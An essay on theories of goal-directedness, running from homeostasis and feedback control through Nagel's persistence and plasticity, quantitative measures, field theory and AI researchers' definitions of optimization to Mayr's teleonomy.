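Bertalanffy wanted general system theory to find principles that hold for systems whatever they are made of. Some critics warned that this could lead to meaningless analogies. He replied that the law of gravitation applies to apples and planets without implying that they are alike in other respects. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it also means that we cannot use an equation shared by a rat and a sink to explain what is special about the rat.

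Bertalanffy wrote that the laws of physics and chemistry apply equally to a living, a sick and a dead dog. He thought the difference lay in how a living body's processes are organized to maintain it. Natural selection might explain this organization, but he objected that self-maintaining systems must exist before they can compete. The objection has force for the first organisms but much less for their descendants, because once animals inherit different rates of building and breakdown, selection can favour the rates that lead to a useful adult size.

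## Homeostasis as feedback control

Animals have sensors that detect changes inside the body, and organs that counteract them. A candle flame also recovers from a light puff of air, but no part of it monitors its size. Many physiologists and engineers have therefore located an organism's goals in these regulators. On this view, a human body has the goal of staying near 37 °C because it senses its temperature, sweats when it gets too hot and shivers when it gets too cold.

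### The constant internal environment

The French physiologist Claude Bernard distinguished the environment an animal lives in from the fluid that surrounds its cells. *Claude Bernard’s route to the isolation of glycogen* quotes his lectures, in which he called the constancy of this internal environment the condition for a free and independent life. For example, a fox can hunt on a cold morning because its muscles are still warm, while a lizard is sluggish. The review article *Homeostasis* says that other scientists largely ignored the idea for fifty years after Bernard first put it forward in 1854.

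Bernard thought that only higher vertebrates were free in this sense, according to *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*. *Kinorhesis* points out that physiologists have since found homeostasis in microbes and plants too.

The American physiologist Walter Cannon introduced the word "homeostasis" in 1926 and set out its principles in a 1929 review. *Addressing the Global Burden of Trauma in Major Surgery* explains that Cannon, like Bertalanffy later, meant a steady state rather than an equilibrium. One of his principles was that a state stays steady only if some factor resists any tendency to change, and resists more strongly as that tendency grows. *Systems Biology* interprets this as a requirement for negative feedback.

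Blood sugar was one of Cannon's examples. An adult's five litres of blood contain only about 5 grams of glucose. If all the glucose from a meal with 75 grams of carbohydrate stayed in the blood, the level would rise sixteenfold. In a healthy person it usually doesn't even double. The pancreas releases insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up glucose, and the liver stores some of the excess as glycogen, a substance that Bernard discovered. When blood sugar falls, the hormones glucagon and adrenaline make the liver turn glycogen back into glucose, as *Claude Bernard, the Founder of Modern Medicine* describes for the liver's part. (The body also acts in advance, releasing a little insulin before the glucose arrives.)

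These opposed mechanisms keep the blood glucose level before breakfast at roughly 0.7 to 1 gram per litre. If it rises above about 1.8 grams per litre, the kidneys start to lose glucose in the urine, which limits the rise but wastes food.

### Purpose as negative feedback

Cannon's colleague Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow extended this idea from physiology to behaviour. Wiener and Bigelow had tried to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback.

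Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, so that the same categories would apply to animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward a final condition. A torpedo that steers toward its target meets this definition. A clock does not, even though it is orderly and its designer had a purpose, because its hands move toward no final condition.

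The torpedo works by negative feedback. Its distance from the correct course determines how it steers, and the steering reduces that distance. The torpedo responds only to its current error, so, as with Bertalanffy's vessel, the future does not affect the present.

The paper is not quite consistent about whether purpose requires feedback. It says all purposeful behaviour may require negative feedback, but it also classes a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although the strike is too fast for the snake to correct. Perhaps the snake needs a signal from the frog to aim but none once it starts to move. Purpose would then require information about the target but not continuous correction.

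Feedback can also keep a system from reaching its goal. If a machine following a light overshoots, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, and may then overshoot by even more in the other direction. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

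### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could change its own feedback. Each of its four units had a pivoting magnet that influenced the others through electric currents. Some patterns of connection brought the magnets back to the centre after a push, while others drove them further away.

If a magnet stayed out of range for too long, a switch in its unit changed the connections by moving to a new position. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four switches allowed 390,625 combinations. Ashby had taken the settings for these positions from a table of random numbers. The switches kept moving until the machine reached a combination that held all four magnets within their limits. When Ashby reversed one of the connections by hand, the magnets swung out of range and the switches moved again until the machine reached another stable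 combination.

A torpedo's error determines which way it turns, whereas the homeostat's switches responded only to whether a magnet was out of range, not to the direction of the correction needed. The machine could therefore recover from a reversed connection, which would make an ordinary regulator push in the wrong direction. In Flint's terms it was very robust, but its search was slow and would have become much slower with more units.

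### Why the accumulated error matters

Suppose a disturbance would raise some variable 10 units above its set point if nothing opposed it. In proportional feedback, the correction is a fixed multiple, the gain, of the current error. If the gain is 9, then

error = 10 − 9 × error

so the error is 1 and the correction is 9. Raising the gain to 99 reduces the error to 0.1. The error cannot reach zero while the disturbance lasts, because with no error there would be no correction either.

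A high gain is also dangerous if the correction arrives late. Suppose the regulator always responds to the error from one step earlier. The first error of 10 leads to a correction of 90, which makes the next error −80 and the one after that 730. These are the growing swings that Rosenblueth and colleagues described.

Integral feedback uses the accumulated error instead. Imagine someone who turns a radiator up slightly every hour for as long as the room is too cold. When the room is warm enough, they stop turning the knob, but it stays where they left it. If I is the correction and k sets how fast it builds up, then

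dI/dt = k × error, where error = 10 − I

The correction stops changing only when the error is zero, which happens at I = 10. If k is 0.5 per hour, the error falls from 10 to 3.7 after two hours and to 0.07 after ten.

### A set point made of two rates

Cells can compute an accumulated error with very simple chemistry. Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2014), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, proposed a controller made of two kinds of molecule that destroy each other. The cell makes the first kind, Z₁, at a constant rate μ. It makes the second, Z₂, at a rate θx, where x is the amount of the regulated substance X. Z₁ stimulates the production of X. If η sets how fast the two molecules annihilate each other, then

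dz₁/dt = μ − ηz₁z₂

dz₂/dt = θx − ηz₁z₂

Each annihilation removes one molecule of each kind, so when we subtract the second equation from the first, the annihilation terms cancel:

d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θx

The surplus of Z₁ over Z₂ therefore records the accumulated error. It stops changing only when x = μ/θ. For example, if μ is 20 per hour and θ is 2 per hour, X settles at 10 units.

Suppose the cell starts to break down X three times as fast. X falls, so the cell makes less Z₂. More Z₁ remains and stimulates production until X returns to 10. In Bertalanffy's model, by contrast, the sugar stayed at its reduced level after the same change. But if the cell cannot make X three times as fast, Z₁ keeps accumulating and X never returns to 10.

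Briat and colleagues used probability theory to show that the controller also works when molecules are few and react at random, with the average amount of X settling at the set point. They note that earlier researchers had found integral feedback in the leading model of how swimming bacteria adjust to a constant chemical signal, and in how yeast controls its internal pressure.

Aoki and colleagues built a version of the antithetic controller in living bacteria in 2019. *Noise in Biomolecular Systems*, a 2022 review, cites work on related circuits in mammalian cells and outside cells. Perfect correction is difficult in growing cells because growth dilutes Z₁ and Z₂, gradually erasing the record of past errors. If growth dilutes them by 10 percent an hour and the cell has 10 more units of Z₁ than of Z₂, X settles at 9.5 instead of 10.

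The set point of 10 is the ratio of two production rates, and no molecule in this controller stores that number. An observer could measure both rates without finding anything that looks like an instruction. Yet the controller is highly retargetable, since doubling μ moves the target to 20.

The antithetic controller and Bertalanffy's vessel are both easy to retarget. Doubling the vessel's inflow, for example, doubles its final level. But the vessel's level also shifts whenever its loss rate changes, while the controller compensates for changes in the breakdown of X, so only μ and θ set its target. The controller represents a set point if that means having a few features that fix the target while the system compensates for changes in the rest, but not if it requires a separate symbol for the number.

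### Does body weight have a set point?

A level that results from balanced flows, like the vessel's, is a settling point. Cannon's principle does not distinguish it from a set point, because the vessel's outflow also increases as the level rises. Recovery from a brief disturbance does not distinguish them either, so we have to impose a lasting change to tell them apart.

| | After a brief disturbance | During a lasting disturbance |
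|---|---|---|
| Vessel with an open drain | Returns to the old level | Settles at a new level |
| Proportional feedback | Returns to the set point | Stays some way off, depending on the gain |
| Integral feedback | Returns to the set point | Returns to the set point |

Researchers disagree about which of these describes human body weight. In the set-point model, the brain compares a signal from body fat with a predetermined level and adjusts hunger and energy use. *Sex matters* notes that researchers have proposed leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, as this signal. Mice that lack leptin overeat and become very fat, which shows that leptin affects eating but not that the brain compares it with a predetermined level.

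The settling-point model needs no such comparison. If a person burns 30 kilocalories a day per kilogram of body weight and eats 2,100 a day, their weight will settle at 70 kilograms. If cheaper or tastier food leads them to eat 2,250, it will settle at 75, because a heavier body burns more.

Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, favour the settling point because a fixed set point is hard to reconcile with the worldwide rise in overweight. The change in food over recent decades resembles a lasting disturbance, and weight has not returned to its old level. Weight regain after a diet is weak evidence for a set point, because the settling-point model also predicts regain if people go back to eating as they did before.

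Defenders of set points can reply that the set point has moved. *Fatness and fitness* argues on evolutionary grounds that animals should have set points that vary with the season and the food supply. This is plausible, but a set point that can move freely is compatible with any weight. Defenders therefore need independent evidence of where the set point is, such as a change in how the brain responds to leptin.

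In a third model, which combines the two, the body actively regulates weight only when it passes an upper or lower limit. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* reports no consensus on which of the three models is correct and suggests that in affluent societies, environment and culture may override whatever biological control exists. Stable weight alone is therefore poor evidence that a body has a target weight.

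### Must a regulator contain a model?

Some theorists have argued that successful regulation requires more than a set point. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They defined a good regulator as one that responds to the state of a system in a way that makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

They proved a weaker result than the title suggests. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the theorem covers only the simplest of the best possible regulators. It also assumes that the regulator has complete information about the system's state and that the same state and response always produce the same outcome.

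Suppose a room has two identical heaters. On cold days, one regulator always uses the first heater, while another tosses a coin to choose between them. Both regulators are equally good because the temperature is the same either way, but only the first regulator has a fixed response to each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby count this fixed matching of responses to states as a model, and their simplicity requirement excludes the coin-tossing regulator as unnecessarily complex. Such a model can be very crude, because the regulator may respond in the same way to many different states.

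Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems in 1976. Under this principle, a controller that completely removes the error under a certain kind of disturbance, and still does so when the details of the controlled system change slightly, must contain something that can generate disturbances of that kind.

An integrator can cancel a constant disturbance because it can hold a constant output when the error is zero. It cannot fully cancel a disturbance that keeps growing. If the disturbance in the earlier example grew by 1 unit per hour, the integral controller would fall behind by 2 units and stay there. To cancel a daily rhythm completely, a controller would need an internal rhythm with the same period. The "model" here is therefore a copy of the disturbance's pattern over time, which may be as simple as a constant.

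*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the regulator sees everything. In the theorem, an observer first chooses a "good set" of acceptable combined states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of states that the combined system never leaves once it has entered.

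Consider a thermostat that turns a heater on when a room cools to 19 °C, turns it off when the room reaches 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the temperature changes by one degree per step, the system cycles through four states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. While the heater is on, this belief implies that the next temperature will be 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads 21, the thermostat switches to "off", and its new belief is again correct. (The belief is vaguer than the reading, which the theorem allows because a believer may forget.)

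Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator, in their sense, can be interpreted this way, but the interpretation may be trivial. They give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so an observer can attribute to it only a single, unchanging belief. The theorem therefore doesn't show that organisms contain models in any demanding sense. They also say that the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the agent.

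Their definition of regulation also differs from convergence because it requires only that the system can stay among good states, not that it moves toward them from elsewhere. Flint's bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, so it would meet this definition even though it is not an optimizing system. Because the observer chooses which states are good, the theorem takes the goal as given and cannot explain where an organism's goals come from.

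### The mouse that never comes

A cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole seems to be trying to catch a mouse, yet it can receive no feedback from a mouse that does not exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this difficulty for behaviour-based theories of goals in 1959, and developed it with the example of the cat in a 1963 book. Matthew Tugby's book *Teleology* traces the objection back to Richard Taylor in 1950. It is a particular problem for Rosenblueth and colleagues, who wrote that reaching a goal requires some signals from it.

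One reply is that the cat has the goal because it would chase a mouse if one appeared. Scheffler answered that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream, but that doesn't mean it is crouching there to get cream. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, adds the opposite case. If the cat's owner offered it salmon just as the mouse came out, the cat might ignore the mouse it had been waiting for. Adding "unless something changes the cat's goal" would exclude such distractions, but it would use the idea of a goal to define a goal.

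The philosopher Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that the feedback involves an internal representation of the target, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. This would explain how a cat can hunt for a mouse that isn't there. Tugby doubts that a thermostat literally represents anything, and suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property of some systems and may not be reducible to patterns of behaviour.

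The objection is much weaker against homeostasis than against hunting. A thermostat receives its signal from the room's current temperature, which exists whether or not the room ever reaches the target, so it still registers an error if the heater is broken. Rosenblueth and colleagues' phrase "signals from the goal" obscures the difference between a target that is an object, such as a torpedo's, and one that is a value, such as a thermostat's.

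Simple regulators also offer an answer to Tugby's question of what makes statements about unrealized outcomes true. If a cell cannot make X fast enough to reach 10 units, it is still true that X would settle at 10 if the cell could. The rates μ and θ make this true, and neither is a goal or an intention.

But Scheffler's problem of competing goals also applies here. At steady state, the first equation gives ηz₁z₂ = μ, so the product of the amounts of Z₁ and Z₂ also returns to μ/η after the breakdown of X changes. An engineer who built the circuit to regulate X would call X the target and the product a side effect, but nothing in the feedback equations gives X that priority.

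## Defining goal-directedness by convergence alone

Feedback can hold several quantities steady at once, and its presence doesn't show which of them is the goal. One response is to ignore the mechanism and look at which outcome a system reliably reaches. In the mid-twentieth century, Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directedness in roughly this way.

Nagel relied on two properties. A system is persistent if it returns to its course toward an outcome after something deflects it, and plastic if it can find such a course from many starting points. (Biologists more often use "plasticity" for the ability of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments.) Tugby gives the example of a falcon, which has both properties because it heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course if the prey moves or something gets in the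 way.

On Nagel's system-property view, a system has a goal if it is persistent and plastic because of how its parts are organized. Its history and its designer's intentions do not matter. A machine that came together by accident could have a goal, and a weapon could be organized to kill people its designer never meant to harm.

### Water in the blood

Nagel's main example is the system that keeps the blood of mammals at about 90 percent water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks or sweats, both rates change by the amount needed to bring the water content back to that level.

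A marble in a bowl also meets both conditions, since it settles at the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. Nagel did not want to say that the marble has a goal, because he thought nearly every process would then have one and the term would be useless. Following Sommerhoff, he added a condition called orthogonality, which requires the variables governing the system to be independent. Within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

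The marble seems to fail this condition because its distance from the bottom fixes the force that pulls it back. No law of nature ties the kidneys' activity to the blood's water content in the same way. A damaged kidney might remove water at the same rate however much the blood contained.

But in a healthy animal the kidneys' rate does depend on the water content, since otherwise the kidneys could not regulate it. Orthogonality therefore can't mean that the variables vary independently while the system is working, and it is unclear what else it could mean.

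### Does orthogonality exclude the marble?

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests several versions of the condition. One of his test cases is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to its resting place. Nobody would say adding a magnet gives a pendulum a goal. A successful condition should therefore exclude the marble and the magnetic pendulum but include the kidneys and muscles.

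| Condition | Marble | Magnetic pendulum | Kidneys and muscles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two independent variables | Excluded | Included | Included |
| At least two independent restoring forces | Excluded | Included | Included |
| Independent restoring forces that are also coordinated | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Restoring forces independent of disturbing forces | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
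| The same, except for any balance that the system itself brings about | Included | Included | Included |

The third condition excludes the kidneys and muscles because each responds only to the water in the blood and not to the other. The last condition is Nagel's own revision. He explained it with the governor of a steam engine, a device whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the usual balance between them must come from how the parts are connected. Bedau replies that the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl also depends on structure, because the marble no longer returns if someone shatters the bowl.

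Nagel needed to distinguish what happens by natural law alone from what happens because of a mechanism. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, McShea (2023) sees no principled way to do this, since a governor obeys natural laws as much as a marble does.

Requiring a more complicated causal connection does not help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum on a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The pendulum would still have no goal, however indirect the connection between disturbance and recovery.

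Bedau does not consider requiring full recovery from a lasting disturbance. If we tilt the bowl and leave it tilted, the marble comes to rest in a new place, whereas a regulator with integral feedback returns to its set point. This requirement would exclude the marble and the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude any organ that relies on proportional feedback, so it does not draw the line where Nagel wanted it.

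*The ground of optimization* avoids the problem by accepting a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. This does not make the term as useless as Nagel feared, because billiard balls and satellites still fail the test. The universe as a whole more or less fails it too. It is drifting toward uniform disorder, but almost all of its possible configurations are already disordered, so the target set is hardly smaller than the basin of attraction. Flint's definition therefore doesn't need orthogonality, provided that we don't expect every optimizing system to have a goal in the ordinary sense.

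### Measuring persistence and plasticity

If goal-directedness is a matter of degree, we might be able to measure it. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose a formula for each of Nagel's two properties. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves something makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so if it moved at random in the same space. P is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move is toward the goal. On a line without walls, R is 0.5. R can be higher or lower near a wall, because the wall rules out some moves.

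Plasticity is

Q = 1/S

S is the slope of the best-fit line on a plot of the length of each path to the goal against its starting distance. If starting 10 centimetres further away adds 10 centimetres to the path, S and Q are both 1. If it adds 50 centimetres, S is 5 and Q is 0.2. Nagel asked only whether a system can reach its goal from different places. Lee and McShea measure directness instead, because even a random walk on a line or a flat surface eventually reaches any given point.

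They first applied the formulas to *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily from one end to the other. These bacteria swim straight for a while, then tumble and set off in a random direction. They climb the gradient because their straight runs last longer when the concentration is increasing.

Lee and McShea checked every half second whether each bacterium had moved up or down the gradient. In one typical stretch of the channel, 13,309 of 25,583 moves, or 52%, were upward. With R at 0.5, P is 0.04. The bias is very slight, but over so many moves it is unlikely to be due to chance.

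Plasticity was 0.714 for bacteria swimming to one arbitrary line across the channel and 0.502 for a line further up the gradient. These figures include only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them. The missing paths probably include many of the most roundabout ones, particularly among bacteria that started far away, so the true plasticity may be lower, though Lee and McShea doubt that the omission biased the result.

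In a second experiment, one person searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The subject moved a finger along the lines of a grid, one point at a time, with about 2.5 centimetres between points. Each of the 40 searches started at the centre. When the finger was one to two units from the source, 89 of 136 moves brought it closer, or about 65 percent, compared with the 38 percent expected by chance. This gives

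P = (0.654 − 0.379)/(1 − 0.379) = 0.44

At distances of up to 12 units, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. It was highest within about four units of the source, where the subject could usually feel the heat. Persistence stayed above zero farther out, probably because the subject avoided the edges and tried to cover new ground, which R does not account for.

The person's plasticity was only 0.176, partly because they were searching blindly until their finger came close enough to the heat. The method also compares steps along the grid with straight-line distance, so even a perfect route to a diagonal target would look longer than necessary.

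Lee and McShea rightly decline to conclude that bacteria are more plastic than people, because the two experiments were so different. But they use the contrast as evidence that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, and it is equally weak evidence for that. Their thought experiment is more convincing. Someone who makes constant progress in tiny zigzags has high persistence but low plasticity. Someone who mostly drifts, but occasionally dashes straight to the goal, has low persistence but high plasticity.

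The formulas cannot show whether the marble has a goal. If the bowl is full of honey, the marble slides to the bottom without overshooting, so P and Q are both close to 1, far above the scores of the bacteria and the person. This would not be a problem for Lee and McShea, because they intend the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no minimum score.

### Guidance from a field

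The same biologist, Daniel McShea, has also proposed an explanation of how things can be persistent and plastic. According to field theory, a larger physical structure surrounds and guides them. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, give the example of a dung beetle rolling a ball of dung away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle uses the Milky Way to keep to a straight line. Because its light reaches the beetle everywhere, the beetle can set off from any point and correct its course after a bump.

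The field can also be inside an organism. Chemical gradients in an embryo, for example, are outside the cells they guide but inside the embryo. McShea and Babcock therefore think it is a mistake to ask whether goals come from inside or outside without saying inside or outside what.

McShea offers field theory as an empirical claim about how goal-directed systems work, not as a definition. He applies it to the white-throated rail, a bird that evolved into a flightless form on the island of Aldabra and died out when the sea covered the island. After the island re-emerged, the same species recolonized it and became flightless again. McShea treats the island's ecology as a field that guided the birds' evolution, and concludes that most evolutionary trends would count as goal-directed to some degree.

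The marble also counts as goal-directed, with gravity as its field. McShea and Babcock say that it is much less goal-directed than a beetle because the marble has no further fields inside it. A beetle has many levels of guidance and many parallel systems that control its growth, hormones and movements. This account fits common sense better than P and Q do, but nobody has quantified it yet.

Field theory explains what guides the beetle, but the field alone does not determine the goal. McShea notes that a restaurant's neon sign draws people to the restaurant, draws moths to the sign itself, and keeps coyotes away. The difference must lie in the people, the moths and the coyotes. A complete account of goals therefore has to include both the field and the internal organization that Nagel emphasized.

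### Which outcome is the goal?

Okasha (2022) argues in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that a system's behaviour is usually compatible with many different goals. For example, any move the bacteria make up the gradient is a move toward every point further up, so P is the same whether the goal is the end of the channel or somewhere beyond it. The bacteria also could not use this chemical as food. The counts of moves would be the same whether we said they were seeking the chemical, food, or just a stronger signal from their receptors.

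Experiments can rule out some possible goals. Freshwater plankton move up and down each day, which probably helps them avoid predators, but researchers can show that the plankton are responding to light by changing it artificially. Choosing between the steps of a single causal chain is harder. If a movement leads to darkness and darkness leads to safety, either darkness or safety could be the goal, and Okasha thinks the choice is partly a matter of convention.

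Organisms also converge on outcomes that nobody would call goals. Animals eventually die, whatever state they start in and whatever treatment they receive, and gravity keeps most organisms near the ground. If persistence and plasticity were enough to define a goal, death and closeness to the ground would be goals.

Flint's definition partly deals with the example of death. There are vastly more ways to arrange an animal's atoms into something dead than into something alive, so death is not a small target set, and the definition excludes it for the same reason it excludes the universe's drift toward disorder. But the size of the target depends on how we describe the outcome. A dead body cools to room temperature from any higher temperature, and room temperature is a very small target.

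Other goals are impossible to reach. The philosopher Douglas Ehring objected in 1984 that Nagel's view cannot account for them, because Nagel required a system to be able to adjust itself to achieve its goal. Tugby describes a related case of Ehring's, a bird of prey that always misjudges its attack and wounds its victims instead of killing them. The bird's behavior converges on wounding even though its goal is to kill.

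Lee and McShea's measure of persistence, P, handles some of these cases because it counts moves toward a goal whether or not anything arrives. It can therefore be high for a moth flying toward a lamp behind glass. Q cannot be calculated without arrivals. Neither formula helps with someone searching for the philosopher's stone, which has no location, or with Ehring's bird, whose every move toward killing its prey is also a move toward wounding it.

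Bedau concludes that goal-directedness should not be defined by convergence. In his view, the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nothing. He imagines an animal with a balance organ made of a marble-like object in a bowl-like one. The marble rolls exactly as before, but now it helps the animal stay upright, so it belongs to a goal-directed system. If he is right, we cannot tell whether a system has a goal by measuring how it moves.

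The example is persuasive, but it may show only that the animal has the goal and uses the marble to achieve it. The condition also needs an account of what is good for an organism. Bedau holds that a plant has interests of its own, such as surviving and flourishing, while the whirlpool in a draining bath has none. But survival and reproduction can conflict. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they die soon afterwards, and males kept away from females live longer. The mating is clearly goal-directed, yet it is hard to call it good for the male. The bacteria also gained nothing by moving toward a chemical they could not eat. Bedau could reply that such behaviour is normally beneficial, but then the goal would depend on more than what the behaviour achieves on a particular occasion.

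Okasha suspects that goal-directed processes may have little in common except that they remind people of someone pursuing an aim. A tadpole becoming a frog, a salamander regrowing a leg and a salmon finding its home stream all reliably reach an end, but explaining one does not help explain the others. He thinks goal-directed processes would form a real category only if they shared some internal feature, such as a state that represents the goal.

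### Optimization and agency in artificial systems

AI researchers have run into several of the same problems. Yudkowsky measures optimization by taking an agent's ranking of possible outcomes and finding the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have arisen spontaneously. The lower this probability, the more optimization must have taken place. The base-2 logarithm of one over the probability gives the amount in bits, so a probability of 1 in 1,024 corresponds to 10 bits.

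The result depends heavily on what we count as spontaneous. Suppose the bottom of a bowl makes up a hundredth of its area. If we compare against a marble placed at random, finding the marble at the bottom scores about 6.6 bits. If we compare against a marble moving under gravity, the score is zero, because the marble was bound to end up there.

This measure gives partial credit to an agent that falls short of its best outcome, so an unreachable goal is less of a problem than it was for Nagel. It also avoids treating death as an animal's goal, since the animal would presumably rank death low, but this depends on someone having supplied the ranking. The measure gives no way to find out what a bacterium or a tree prefers, which is the question Okasha raises.

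Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, points out in a review published with *The ground of optimization* that the phrase "despite perturbations" in Flint's definition is redundant. If a perturbation leaves the system inside its basin of attraction, the system will by definition still reach the target set.

This is correct for a single push. But a marble that would stay in the bowl after either of two pushes alone can still leave it if the second push comes before the marble has rolled back. Lasting changes, such as tilting the bowl, can also move the target. Robustness is therefore still worth measuring, even if the definition does not need to mention it.

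Kosoy also argues that Flint's definition leaves out learning, the most important feature of agents. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If the definition doesn't require learning, Kosoy says, a discussion of the risks from optimization would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different solutions than AI risk does.

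Flint could reply that the environment is part of the configuration, so a system that succeeds in many environments has a wide basin. But a marble settles at the lowest point of bowls of many shapes without learning anything about them, so learning must involve more than success in unfamiliar surroundings. Ashby's homeostat comes closer to learning, because it kept the connections that worked. Requiring learning would probably exclude much of what organisms do, including a good deal of homeostasis. That may be acceptable in a definition of agency, but it is a reason not to require learning for optimization in general.

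Rohin Shah, who also works on AI alignment, has raised a version of the objection that the same behaviour fits many goals. Researchers often describe an agent as maximizing a utility function, which assigns a score to each possible outcome. Shah observes that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly what happened and 0 to everything else. A useful definition of goal-directedness therefore has to restrict which functions count as goals.

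Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg developed a formal method that does this by favouring simple explanations. They used it to compare two explanations for the path of something moving through a small simulated world. A "device" follows a mechanical rule that sets its next action based on what has happened so far, while an "agent" learns about its surroundings and pursues a goal. The method calculates how probable each explanation is, given the path. It classified movement in circles as device-like and movement straight to a particular zone as agent-like.

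This approach excludes the marble better than orthogonality does, because a short mechanical rule predicts the marble's path and positing a goal adds nothing to the prediction. It also rules out Shah's contrived utility functions, which are as complicated as the behaviour they describe. But it gives no way to choose between two equally simple goals that fit the same path, such as two points further up a bacterium's gradient. It would not satisfy Bedau either, since a simulated dot can head straight for a zone without benefiting anything.

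## Mayr's teleonomy and explanation by evolved programs

If the same behaviour can fit many goals, as Okasha argues, we may have to look inside the organism to explain its goals. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr did this. He thought that a process has a goal when a program shaped by natural selection guides it toward that goal. On this view, a warbler flying south has a goal, unlike a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, because the warbler inherited instructions for migrating.

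### A new word for an old way of speaking

Biologists often say things like "the turtle swims to the shore in order to lay her eggs". Mayr (1992) writes in *The Idea of Teleology* that philosophers objected to such sentences and tried to eliminate them from biology. One worry was that these sentences make a future event, the laying of the eggs, sound like the cause of the swimming.

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic" instead of "teleological". Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, explains that Pittendrigh wanted to separate description from explanation. We can see that the turtle's behaviour leads to egg-laying before we know what causes it, and saying so does not commit us to the idea that the end is the cause. (Pittendrigh thought the word was his own invention, but the psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937 to describe what people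 habitually try to do, without attributing it to inner traits.)

In 1961, Mayr narrowed the meaning of "teleonomy" to cover only systems that work by a program. Peluffo (2015), in *The "Genetic Program"*, traces the program metaphor to Mayr's paper and to one published the same year by the French molecular biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod. Neither paper contains the exact phrase "genetic program".

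*Teleological and Teleonomic* (MacNeill, 2006) summarizes the distinction Mayr drew in 1974 between teleonomic processes and what he called teleomatic ones. Teleomatic processes, such as a red-hot iron bar cooling to the temperature of its surroundings or a rock falling to the ground, reach their end states through physical laws alone. Teleonomic processes, such as a fertilized egg developing into an adult or beavers building a dam, are guided by a program. They also obey physical laws, and Mayr insisted that explanations of them are entirely causal.

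Natural selection produces programs, but it has no program of its own and cannot plan. Mayr therefore held that the evolution of birds cannot have a goal, although an individual bird can. McShea, by contrast, counts most evolutionary trends as goal-directed to some degree.

Mayr also distinguished a goal from an endpoint. In a teleonomic process, a program specifies the end before the process begins. A rainstorm stops, but stopping is not its goal, because no program specified it in advance. This distinction helps explain how an organism can have a goal it never reaches. A salmon can still be heading for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up, because the program that guides it still exists.

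Okasha notes that Mayr's account also requires the process to stop when it reaches its goal. This condition fits a salmon's journey better than the control of body temperature, which Mayr also counted as teleonomic. A bout of shivering ends when the body is warm enough, but temperature regulation continues for as long as the animal lives.

### Causes that come first

In 1961, Mayr gave the example of a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The warbler eats insects, so it would have starved if it had stayed for the winter. But the coming winter could not have caused it to leave in August.

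Two of the causes Mayr listed were present at the time. The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air had arrived with a north wind. The other causes lay in the past. Over many generations, warblers that responded to such signals had survived past winters better than those that did not, so this bird inherited the response. A screech owl nesting next to it had not inherited the response, so it stayed.

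Mayr's explanation by an evolved program removes any backward causation, but Rosenblueth and colleagues' torpedo and Bertalanffy's vessel need neither backward causation nor an evolved program. Avoiding backward causation is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer Mayr's view to theirs.

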